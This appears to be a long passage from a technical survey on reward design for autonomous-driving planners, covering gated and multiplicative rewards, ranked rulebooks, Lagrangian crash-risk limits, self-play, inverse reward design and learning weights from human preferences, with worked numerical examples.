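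Most of this excess speed came from imitation, since the released planner was only 0.18 metres per second too fast. The reward for the whole plan did not correct it, and the planner ended up 0.70 metres per second too fast. That small increase doesn't obviously explain why collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2%, so the reward may have done other harm.

The solution was to score the drive that results from repeated planning instead of the plan itself. During training, the simulated car carries out the first part of a plan, and the planner receives the car's new speed and position before planning again. The camera images still come from the recording, which works for a few seconds because the car stays close to where the human drove. Scoring the resulting drive with the same formula raised success from 78.1% to 94.4%.

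The human motion anchor adds a check on how much the car changes speed at the start of a plan:

reward = score of the executed drive × (0.5 + 0.5 × H)

H is 1 if the change in speed is no more than 1 metre per second outside the range of human drivers in similar conditions. It falls to 0 over the next metre per second, and is also 0 if the car crashes or leaves the road during that first part. If a drive scores 0.9 and its first speed change is 1.5 metres per second above the human range, H is 0.5 and the reward is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675.

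The anchor raised the success rate only from 94.4% to 95.2%, or about two more successes in 270 runs, so most of the repair came from scoring the executed drive. But the anchor brought the open-loop score back to where it was after imitation. Generating new camera images throughout training gave a 93.0% success rate, but each simulated drive took 17 seconds to compute instead of 0.9.

The reversal didn't appear when the researchers repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data. Rewarding the whole plan raised closed-loop success from 88.3% to 89.6%, and the repaired reward raised it to 90.9%. Rewarding whole plans can therefore help in one setting and hurt in another, and the open-loop score isn't enough to tell which.

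### What to log during training

A team can catch many of these faults by testing each saved version of the planner on the same fixed scenes and recording more than the total score.

| What to log | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Motion behind each pass mark | Peak jerk, peak acceleration and lowest time to collision, in their own units | The values worsen while the pass rate stays the same |
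| Behaviour the score omits | Distance driven against traffic, or braking forced on others | Any rise as the score improves |
| Plan and motion | Peak acceleration of the plan and of the car, and the distance between their paths | The plan gets rougher while the car's motion hardly changes |
| Starting speed | Speed in the first part of the plan minus current speed, on fixed images | Plans start too fast even where the car should hold its speed |
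| Changes between plans | Speed in the new plan minus speed in the old plan, for the same moment | Nearly all the changes go the same way |
| Closed-loop failures | Collisions, road departures, rule violations and stalls, counted separately | They rise with the open-loop score, or only under one way of executing plans |

The average progress score can be misleading because a plan that fails a gate also gets zero for progress. NoRD's average rose by 0.091 after training, even though its plans became slower and shorter, because the share of plans that passed the gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Average progress among the plans that passed stayed at about 0.85. A team should log the pass rate and the average progress of passing plans separately.

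Safety tests also need matching scenes in which nothing goes wrong. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained planners to handle pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. They paired each scene with an otherwise identical one without the pedestrian. When they left the scenes without pedestrians out of the training data, the planner's plans avoided a collision in 94.4% of the pedestrian scenes, far more than with the full data, but it did so by braking indiscriminately. This training used demonstrations rather than a reward, but a reward with a heavy collision penalty could produce the same behavior.

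Teams should also log how far the planner's behaviour has moved from that of its starting version. A common measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions give to the same actions. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) trained planners first for progress and then for safety. The first stage made safety worse and the second restored it, so a log of only the first stage would have been misleading. Training collapsed when the researchers removed the penalty on KL divergence.

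A large change in behaviour is a reason to inspect the planner, but it doesn't show whether the driving has become better or worse. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each method they reported had an AUC below 60% on at least one task, which is little better than guessing. A team that relied only on one of these methods could miss a planner that had learned to stop cars on the slip road.

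## Replacing the sum: gates, priorities and simpler rewards

When training exposes a fault in a weighted sum, an engineer can change how the terms combine instead of adjusting the weights again. The engineer can multiply some terms, rank them, set a limit on risk, or drop most of them, and still write the objective by hand.

### Gates and early termination

In a sum, breaking a rule loses the same number of points whatever else the car does, so enough extra progress always makes up for it. In a product, the loss depends on the rest of the score, because a factor of ½ halves whatever the plan has earned and a gate at zero removes all of it. A collision gate would therefore fix a reward like CIRL's, under which a car makes up the penalty for hitting a vehicle in a sixth of a second.

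A gate depends only on which side of its threshold a plan falls. If one corner of the car stays a centimetre inside the drivable area, the plan keeps its full score, and if the corner goes a centimetre outside, the plan scores 0. The planner therefore gains nothing by leaving more room. Plans that fail the gate also all score the same, even if some are more dangerous than others. If a lorry pulls out and the car can't avoid hitting it, a plan that brakes and hits the lorry at 5 metres per second scores 0, and so does one that hits it at 15, so the gate gives the planner no reason to brake.

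Gates also don't limit how often a car crashes, because the score still averages across scenes. In PDMS, a parked car usually gets full marks for time to collision and comfort and nothing for progress, which comes to 7/12, or 0.58. A planner that drives perfectly in 60% of scenes and hits someone in the other 40% scores higher, with an average of 0.60.

Early termination works like a gate on the rest of the drive. The simulator ends the drive when the car crashes, so the car loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. A later crash therefore loses less. If a route gives 100 points spread evenly along its length, a crash a tenth of the way through loses 90 points and a crash just before the destination loses almost none, even if both do the same harm.

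### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, developed for cars at the self-driving company nuTonomy, that avoids setting weights between important rules. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is 0 if the car obeys the rule. A rulebook ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it has a higher violation score, it has a lower score on some higher-ranked rule.

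Their example is a blocked lane with four possible paths. It fits the double-parked van if the road has a solid centre line. A 1 means the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the van | Crosses the line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| C: cross the line and pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | Third |
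| D: cross further and pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. Clearance and the line rank between them, with neither above the other. B, C and D all beat A because they get past. C beats D because it is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't rank B against C, since B is better on the line, C is better on clearance, and neither rule outranks the other, so the planner may choose either.

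An engineer who cares which one the planner chooses has to rank the two rules. The order is C, D, B, A if the clearance rule ranks above the line rule, and B, C, D, A if the line rule ranks higher. When Censi and colleagues ran their planner with each ranking, it crossed the line to give a stationary vehicle room under the first and stayed in its lane under the second.

If the car is going too fast to stop behind the van, path A leads to a collision. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions first, above not crossing a solid line, so the car crosses the line if the other lane is empty. Because the rules are ranked, nobody has to decide how many line crossings are as bad as one crash.

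The engineer still has to choose how to score each violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds spent above it, or multiplying those seconds by the largest excess. Ten seconds at 46 km/h scores 10 on both measures, while five seconds at 90 km/h scores 5 on the first and 225 on the second, so the first measure ranks driving at 90 as the lesser violation. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking lowers the violation score even when the car can't avoid the crash.

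A ranking can also produce choices that many people would dislike. In one test, the planner registered that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and it couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by someone else, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder but the operator would be protected from blame.

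### Trivial gains and tolerances

Under a strict ranking, any improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Suppose clearance ranks above comfort and the clearance rule requires 1 metre. A plan that passes a van smoothly with 0.99 metres loses to one that swerves violently to leave 1 metre, even though the sensors may not be accurate to a centimetre. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) first compares two drives by the highest-ranked rule each one breaks. A drive that barely breaks the clearance rule ranks below one that breaks only lower-ranked rules by leaving its lane, speeding and braking harshly.

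Crash risk makes this worse. If risk ranks above time, a car at the intersection refuses a gap with a one-in-a-million crash risk whenever waiting is slightly safer, so on a busy road it might wait for hours.

The usual solution is to add a tolerance, so that small differences on one rule count as a tie and the next rule breaks it. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compared two methods of planning with ranked rules on recorded traffic. With a tolerance of 0.001 on each rule, the two methods tied in 117 of 150 scenes.

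Larger tolerances need care because they can make the comparisons form a cycle. This can happen when a planner ignores clearance differences of up to 10 centimetres and then chooses the option with less delay.

| Plan | Short of the desired clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 20 s |
| B | 6 cm | 10 s |
| C | 12 cm | 0 s |

B beats A, because they tie on clearance and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because its clearance is 12 centimetres greater, which is more than the tolerance. These preferences break transitivity, one of the four conditions of expected-utility theory. The planner can avoid the cycle by finding the best clearance available, keeping every plan within 10 centimetres of it, and choosing the quickest of those. Here it keeps A and B and chooses B.

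Someone has to choose each tolerance, as well as the thresholds in the rules themselves. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, including a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, and tightens selected thresholds by a factor of 1.25. Its rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no plan can break, so a plan could satisfy the whole rulebook without ever signalling. Other rules measure only how closely the car follows the recorded human path.

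Censi and colleagues still allow weights within each rank. Engineers can combine equally ranked rules in a weighted sum, and in one test the choice of weight changed where the car moved over before a junction. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups, so many rules would share a group. They also argue that regulators, not engineers, should decide how the rules on safety and liability rank, after public debate.

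The Reasonable Crowd study is still the best evidence on whether rankings match people's judgement. In it, the experts' ranking did almost as well as the fitted weighted sum.

### Limiting risk

A tolerance on crash risk is close to a simpler instruction, which is to make as much progress as possible while keeping the risk below a limit. Engineers can train a policy to do this with a Lagrangian, a formula that combines the objective and the limit:

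L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (K(π) − d)

J is the average return of policy π without any crash penalty, K is its crash risk per turn, and d is the limit. The multiplier λ can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to raise L, and after each round it also adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (K(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. If the car crashes too often, λ rises, and if it crashes less than the limit allows, λ falls. The term λ · d does not depend on the policy, so the policy is maximising J − λ · K. This is the ordinary weighted sum with a crash penalty of λ, except that the engineer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

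This helps when the rest of the reward changes. If an engineer doubles the points lost for waiting, a car with a fixed crash penalty starts taking riskier gaps. With a limit, λ rises until the risk is back within the limit. Most people would also find it easier to say how often a car may crash than how many points to deduct for one.

The resulting policy may still surprise the engineer, because it can meet the limit on average while exceeding it on individual turns. In the earlier left turn example, going now saved 18 points before counting the crash risk of 0.001, and the engineer wanted at most one crash in 52,000 turns. Suppose every turn offers that same gap. While λ is below 18,000, the car always goes and the risk is too high, so λ rises. Above 18,000, the car always waits and the risk drops to zero, so λ falls. The best policy that meets the limit takes the gap at random, on average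 once in every 52 turns. The average risk is then exactly one in 52,000, but the passenger faces the full risk of 0.001 each time the car takes the gap. The engineer needed 936,000 points when setting the penalty by hand because that penalty had to keep every turn below the limit.

The multiplier is also hard to set because crashes are rare. At one crash in 52,000 turns, more than 80% of batches of 10,000 simulated turns contain no crash. The algorithm would lower λ after most batches and raise it sharply after a batch with a crash. The algorithm could use predicted risk instead, but the prediction software in the example never gave a risk below 0.0001, which is five times the limit. Every turn would therefore appear to exceed the limit, and λ would keep rising as long as the car made more than an occasional turn.

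### CaRL and the case for fewer terms

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem with driving rewards is the many terms added together in them. Its main comparison is with Roach, a well-known planner whose reward adds terms for speed, position and direction. In Roach's speed term, simple hand-written rules set a target speed, and the car earns more the closer its speed is to that target. The target at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns a steady reward. Some of the cars that Jaeger and colleagues trained on this reward learned to sit through green lights and wait for the next red.

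CaRL's reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points and the car can't collect more by waiting. The p's are factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults. Crashing, leaving the road, running a red light and three other faults end the drive. T is 1 for crashing or running a red light and 0 for the rest.

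The factor for speeding falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. At 34 km/h in a 30 zone, the car covers 13% more road per second but earns only half as much for each metre, so speeding lowers its reward. Driving in the oncoming lane earns nothing. If a car on a 1-kilometre route spends 20 metres there to pass a double-parked van, it loses 2 points, which is less than it would lose by staying behind the van and never finishing the route. The reward therefore favours passing without needing an exception for parked vans.

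When the reward is a product, a factor has no effect while progress is zero, so a car that brakes violently to a halt would lose no reward at that moment. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the comfort and time-to-collision factors in force for 500 steps after a breach. In nuPlan, the factors stay in force until the end of the scene, so a car that has broken the time-to-collision limit once loses nothing more by breaking it again.

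The experiments measured driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. The researchers varied the mini-batch size, the number of samples the training algorithm uses for each update. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect data at once.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
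|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The detailed guidance in Roach's reward helped with small mini-batches, but with large ones training got stuck on a policy that didn't drive on many routes, because standing still scored well on position and direction. CaRL's reward didn't have this problem. Increasing its training from 10 million samples to 300 million raised its driving score from 31 to 64, far above Roach's 22 and slightly above the best imitation-trained planner. A rule-based planner given advance information about upcoming hazards scored 73.

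These results show that a reward with fewer competing terms can be easier to train on at scale. They are weaker evidence that multiplying terms is better than adding them. In nuPlan, whose score includes a weighted sum, Jaeger and colleagues trained another version that added progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as the score. It scored 93.1 in reactive traffic, compared with 90.6 for the original, though it also trained on twice as many samples. A similar reward did badly in CARLA, where cars can learn to stay parked. Together, the results suggest that a planner scores best when its reward resembles the test, as long as training doesn't get stuck.

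CaRL's reward is also less simple than it sounds. It has six faults that end the drive and five factors, each with hand-chosen limits. Without the factor for distance from the lane centre, the car still learned to drive, but it ignored lanes and its driving looked unnatural.

The reward also fails the preference-ordering check that Knox and colleagues proposed, because a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep T small so that an untrained car isn't discouraged from driving. In nuPlan they add a bonus for every moment without a crash, worth 60 of the 100 points. A parked car then scores 60 and a car that crashes halfway scores about 50, which is the right order. But a car that finished one drive in five and crashed halfway through the other four would still score as well as the parked car, although the trained planner was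 far safer than that.

### Simple rewards and self-play

Self-play takes the argument for scale further. One policy controls all the cars in a simulation, so each car practises against copies of itself, and the traffic gets more skilful as the policy improves. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy this way on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human data. They report that it beat earlier planners on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that performance keeps improving with more self-play, and that the skills carry over to images from real roads.

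Supporters of simple rewards can therefore argue strongly that each added term could reward the wrong thing, and that a car that practises long enough can learn for itself to brake early, leave room and merge smoothly. Apple's result supports the claim about practice better than the claim about simplicity. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in Apple's reward. Apple also varied the weights during training so that the cars met drivers with different priorities.

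Sisask et al. tried to build a similar system, but practice didn't teach their cars some of the habits people expect. They penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. They didn't reward obeying stop lines because they expected cars to yield when necessary. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who has priority, and a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to stop.

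Their models were about a tenth of the size of Apple's and had much less training, so more scale might fix some of these faults, but it probably would not fix the priority rule. If every car is a copy of the same policy, any consistent convention avoids crashes, and nothing in the reward favours the human one. Cornelisse and colleagues make the same point about rewards based only on reaching a destination safely, which a car could satisfy by driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

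### Training on a few goals and checking the rest later

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how well self-play policies cope with other kinds of traffic. They trained a policy on a reward with only three terms, for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, then tested it in 1,000 difficult scenes chosen for their interactions, such as merges and blocked lanes. The policy caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when the other cars were copies of itself, 4.0% when they followed a standard rule-based model, and 21.2% when they replayed recorded human driving.

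The last figure probably overstates the danger, because replayed drivers can't brake or swerve. It also depends on which scenes are used. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes it was 9.5%, and Cornelisse and colleagues found 2.1% for a policy with a similar reward, also on random scenes. But the rule-based cars did react, and the policy still hit them eight times as often as it hit its own copies. More training didn't steadily close that gap, and the gap was even larger for a policy whose reward had extra terms for comfort and lane position. This also matters for anyone who limits crash risk during training, since a policy could meet a 1% limit among its own copies and exceed it among other drivers.

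Distelzweig and colleagues then built a hybrid planner that leaves comfort and lane position out of training and checks them while driving. At each step, the rule-based PDM-Closed proposes 15 plans and scores them. If at least one scores above zero, the car follows the best. If every plan would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the planner takes the trained policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for one second, scores the results for safety, progress, comfort and lane position, and chooses the best.

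This is useful when a lane is blocked, because PDM-Closed can't change lanes and would wait behind an obstacle indefinitely. It also lets an engineer change the comfort weight without retraining. However, the one-second check assumes that other cars hold their speed and direction, so the planner can't predict that a driver will make room for it or have to brake. When the researchers extended the check beyond a second in the difficult scenes, scores gradually fell.

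The hybrid had the highest benchmark score in nearly every kind of traffic. The table gives the results for the difficult scenes with replayed human drivers.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Caused a collision | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 21.2% | 3.1% | 20.6 |
| Self-play policy | 63.7% | 21.2% | 38.8 |
| Hybrid | 57.3% | 14.6% | 41.7 |

The hybrid scores twice as high as PDM-Closed while causing nearly five times as many collisions. This is possible because the benchmark's gates give a scene zero if the car causes a collision or doesn't reach the goal before the scene ends. A car that waits safely behind a van until the scene ends therefore scores the same as one that hits it. For readers who think a crash is worse than a late arrival, the collision column is more useful than the score.

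### What the benchmarks don't ask people

These benchmarks measure comfort with fixed limits, and none of their scores comes from asking passengers or other road users what they thought of the driving. A planner can break the limits often and still score well overall, because comfort makes up only a fifth of the score for a successful scene, a share the researchers chose themselves. In the difficult scenes, the self-play policy scored between 25 and 29 out of 100 for comfort, depending on the traffic, and the hybrid scored between 39 and 55. PDM-Closed scored at least 84.

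CaRL's comfort limits in CARLA are too loose to ensure a comfortable ride. They allow sideways acceleration of 9 m/s², nearly five times the level that people in the moving simulator called "terrible". Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the driving might not be comfortable in a real car.

These rewards leave out courtesy. A self-play policy learns that other cars will brake for it, because its copies do, and no term penalises the car for relying on that. Sisask et al. also staged 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and the car stopped in only 39% of them. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car drove across in front of them in 15% of scenes and passed behind them in 71%. A collision count would record almost none of this as a problem, though the pedestrian might consider it one.

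## Learning from human driving and human choices

An engineer who drops reward terms or multiplies them still has to guess what people want. Engineers can instead learn some or all of the objective from people by recording how they drive, asking which of two drives they prefer, or letting them take over the controls. Some methods keep the written reward but treat it as uncertain. Others keep its terms and learn the weights, and a few need no written reward.

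### Treating the written reward as evidence

Suppose an engineer writes a reward, tests it only on dry roads, and so never sees the need to penalize speed on wet ones. A planner that optimizes the reward as written will drive just as fast in the rain.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the planner treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the engineer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the scenes the engineer had in mind. In symbols,

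P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ) / Z(w)

w is a candidate set of true weights, and P(w) is how plausible it was beforehand. φ lists how much progress, jerk and so on the car accumulates when it follows the written reward in the test scenes, so w·φ is the return for that driving under the candidate weights. A larger β means more trust in the engineer's skill, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that give all driving a high return. If the test scenes contain no wet roads, the formula gives no information about the weight on wet-road speed.

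Suppose three candidate reward functions are equally plausible. Each gives 1 point for every metre per second of speed, but on a wet road they subtract 0, 0.5 and 2 points respectively for every metre per second above 10.

| Speed on a wet road | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 20 | 15 | 0 | 11.7 | 0 |
| 10 m/s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

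A planner that maximises the average reward across the candidates drives at 20, and one that maximises the worst-case reward drives at 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst case, because averaging over the candidates is the same as planning with one average set of weights, which ignores the uncertainty.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer's map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through it. The cautious robot avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor readings. It did worse when the readings first went through a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, since the classifier could label lava as target. A car whose perception software sorts everything into a few known types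 could have the same problem.

The worst-case rule also needs a common zero point. If staying parked scores zero under every candidate, the car sets off only when every candidate scores driving above zero, so one candidate that gives driving a very low score can keep it parked. When the researchers compared several zero points, they got the best results by measuring each path against typical behaviour in the designer's own scenes.

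The main drawback of this caution is that the planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. A harmless new road surface could slow the car as much as ice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the planner should query the designer in such cases. They also warn that the method can't work well unless the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. If all the candidates are weighted sums and people's preferences aren't, every candidate will be wrong.

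*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the designer's work by asking for a separate reward for each scene and treating all of them as evidence about one true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* goes further by proposing new scenes for the designer to consider, chosen from 64 candidates. The written reward quickly came close to the true one when there were several scenes to design for, but the designer was a computer simulation, and real engineers may make the same mistake in every scene.

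### Letting passengers set the weights

Another approach keeps the terms but lets each passenger choose their weights, as in the planner that Surmann and colleagues trained. On one turn, the car's sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with all the weight on comfort and peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness. That peak is more than twice the level that people in the moving simulator called "terrible".

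The comfort setting also made the car slow, averaging about 2 metres per second on that turn. At every step, ten times a second, the comfort term adds a constant 1.2 points and subtracts points for abrupt changes, so a car that takes longer collects the constant more times. This may have encouraged slow driving, even though a separate reward for progress, which passengers can't change, works against it and a drive ends after 20 seconds without progress.

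The planner completed an average of only 57% of its route across all the settings, and the simulation ignored traffic lights. No passengers took part, and real passengers might not know which settings they would enjoy, since many of Basu and colleagues' participants couldn't recognise their own driving.

### Inferring the weights from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require people to know their own weights, because it infers them from recordings. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, describes the maximum-entropy version, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose drives with a high return:

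P(drive) ∝ exp(return)

The computer searches for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. Suppose drivers at a junction go in 60% of cases and wait in 40%. Going must then have a return about 0.4 higher than waiting, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. If going saves 4 seconds but leaves 2 metres less room than waiting, any weights with 4 · w_time − 2 · w_room = 0.4 fit the data. The table shows what three such rewards predict at this junction and at a tighter one, where going leaves 4 metres less room than waiting.

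| Points per second saved | Points per metre of room | Share who go, 2 m less room | Share who go, 4 m less room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 1.1 | 2 | 60% | 3% |

The first reward gives no weight to room, yet it fits the recordings from the first junction as well as the others do. Recordings from tighter junctions would distinguish the three rewards, but people avoid dangerous situations, so the most useful scenes are rare. Knox and colleagues estimated that sober 16- to 17-year-old Americans crash about once every 75,000 km. At that rate, 10,000 km of recordings would have about a seven-in-eight chance of containing no crash.

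Inferring reward weights can still work better than choosing them by hand. *Driving with Style* (2019) reports that rewards learned for specific driving situations produced a better driving style than experts had achieved by manual tuning.

Recordings of human driving also contain bad habits, and Koev describes how these can affect a single reward fitted to a mixture of drivers. If half are cautious and half are pushy, the learned reward may settle on either style or swing between them. If most are safe and a few are dangerous, the reward partly reflects the dangerous drivers' aims, and the resulting policy crashes more often than one safe driver would.

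Koev's solution adds a hand-written term for how the car affects its neighbours. An angle sets how much this term counts, as in social value orientation. The term steered the learned policy towards the chosen style in two grid worlds and a simulated intersection. The demonstrations came from computer-generated drivers whose styles were known in advance, but real recordings don't include drivers' styles. An engineer also again has to decide how courteous the car should be.

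### One choice between two left turns

People can reject a drive that many drivers would have made, so asking them to compare drives is one way to keep bad habits out of a reward. The usual method for learning from such answers is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G_A) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B))

G is the return. If the two returns are equal, the formula gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's return is 2 points higher, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person will choose A.

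Suppose someone compares the two left turns from the intersection example. In one, the car turns immediately, clears the lane with 1.3 seconds to spare and delays the oncoming driver by 2 seconds. In the other, the car waits 20 seconds for a clear road. The current reward has three penalties.

| Term | Go now | Wait | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, in tens of seconds | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
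| Clearing the lane with under 2 s to spare | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Delay to the oncoming driver, in seconds | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Going has a return of −1.5 and waiting has −2, so the formula gives a 62% chance that the person prefers going. The person chooses waiting. Each penalty then changes by

step size × 0.62 × (amount in the rejected drive − amount in the chosen drive)

where 0.62 measures how surprising the answer was. With a step size of 0.1, the waiting penalty falls by 0.12 and the other two rise by 0.06 and 0.12. The returns become −1.81 and −1.75, and the predicted chance that this person would choose waiting rises from 38% to 52%.

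All three penalties change because one answer can't show which difference mattered. The person may have worried about the gap, felt sorry for the oncoming driver or been in no hurry. The effect of the step also depends on the units. If waiting were measured in seconds, with a starting penalty of 0.1 per second, the same step would change that penalty to −1.1, and the reward would *give* the car 1.1 points for every second it waited. Engineers therefore need to put the terms on similar scales before learning begins.

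A well-chosen question can reveal much more than a random one. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues published a method for selecting which comparisons to ask about. Asking about the first junction can't distinguish between the three rewards inferred from the junction recordings, because all three predict the same answer. At the tighter junction, they disagree. If the three start out equally likely and the person chooses to wait, the chance that the correct reward is the one that ignores room falls from 33% to 18%. If the person chooses to go, it rises to 75%.

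People usually answer such questions by watching videos, so they can't feel a jolt or the fear of a late stop. Zhuang and colleagues used brain recordings partly because ranking replayed clips is slow and may miss how people react in the moment. Their participants drove instead of watching videos, but they did so in a virtual-reality headset. The researchers excluded 12 of the 32 recruits because of motion sickness or too little engagement with the task.

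### Fast, aggressive and timid styles

Some answers are mistakes, and others depend on things the reward doesn't measure. Standard Bradley-Terry training, which minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, keeps trying to fit them. Muslimani and colleagues designed Soft-TAC to be less sensitive to such answers. It turns the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient into a smooth formula that a computer can maximise:

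average of y · tanh(α · (G_A − G_B))

y is 1 if the person preferred A and −1 if they preferred B, and α sets how quickly the formula levels off. Suppose the reward currently puts the wrong drive 3 points ahead. Cross-entropy then pushes the two returns together with 95% of its maximum force. With α at 1, Soft-TAC uses only 1% of its maximum. A few wrong answers therefore do little damage. The drawback is that Soft-TAC also largely ignores a *correct* answer that the reward gets badly wrong, and in driving that might be the one comparison involving a pedestrian.

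Muslimani and colleagues used the method to learn three driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They learned only one or two weights for each style and left the rest of the reward as it was.

| Style | Weight learned | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Hand-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

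The fast agent averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 276.0 for the hand-set reward and 277.7 for cross-entropy. The timid agent had fewer collisions, attempted fewer overtakes and finished lower than the agent trained on the hand-set reward. The aggressive agent hit other cars and left the track more often, but it didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher.

The aggressive result shows how a learned reward can go wrong. In the comparisons, the more aggressive races had more overtaking attempts but also more collisions, so both learning methods cut the collision penalty to almost nothing. Someone who asked for assertive driving would probably still want collisions penalized.

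These experiments also didn't test whether Soft-TAC can discover what a passenger wants. The researchers ranked races by lap time for the fast style, and by signs such as collisions and overtaking attempts for the other two. The results show that Soft-TAC can recover a known preference from 1,429 comparisons for speed and 118 for the other styles.

A neural network can learn a reward without any hand-written terms. Muslimani and colleagues tried this on a simulated hopping robot, using human ratings that gave about 5,700 comparisons per person. Policies trained on the learned rewards scored 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy on the task's own reward, while policies trained directly on that reward scored 2,540. Thousands of comparisons clearly didn't reproduce the task's reward, though part of the gap may be because raters wanted something different from what it measures.

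### Checking what a reward has learned

Researchers often test these methods on simulated people whose true weights they know. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) show in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that two common measures of success can mislead. One is how close the learned weights are to the true ones. The other is how well the resulting path scores under the true weights in the training scene.

In their example, a robot's user cares equally about path length and jerk, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate is 0.4 and 0.6, and the other is 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights, where 1 is perfect. The table shows how many fewer points each estimate's path scores than the best path under the user's weights.

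| Estimated weights (length, jerk) | Alignment | Loss in scene 1 | Loss in scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

An engineer can't tell the estimates apart by alignment, and one who tested them only in the first scene would pick the one that does worse in the second. A small change in weights can leave the best path unchanged or move it to the other side of an obstacle. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the worst-case loss can be arbitrarily large for any alignment below 1, however close, and that good results in a training scene guarantee nothing about a test scene.

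The problem also appeared in randomly generated cases. In a driving simulation with four terms, the correlation between alignment and path quality averaged 0.45, ranging from −0.39 to 0.96 depending on the user and the scene. The correlation between path quality in training scenes and in test scenes averaged 0.48. The researchers drew the estimates at random instead of learning them, so learned estimates may behave better. Still, an engineer should judge a learned reward by the driving it produces in many new scenes, including some chosen because small changes in the weights would change the path.

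### Rewards written by language models

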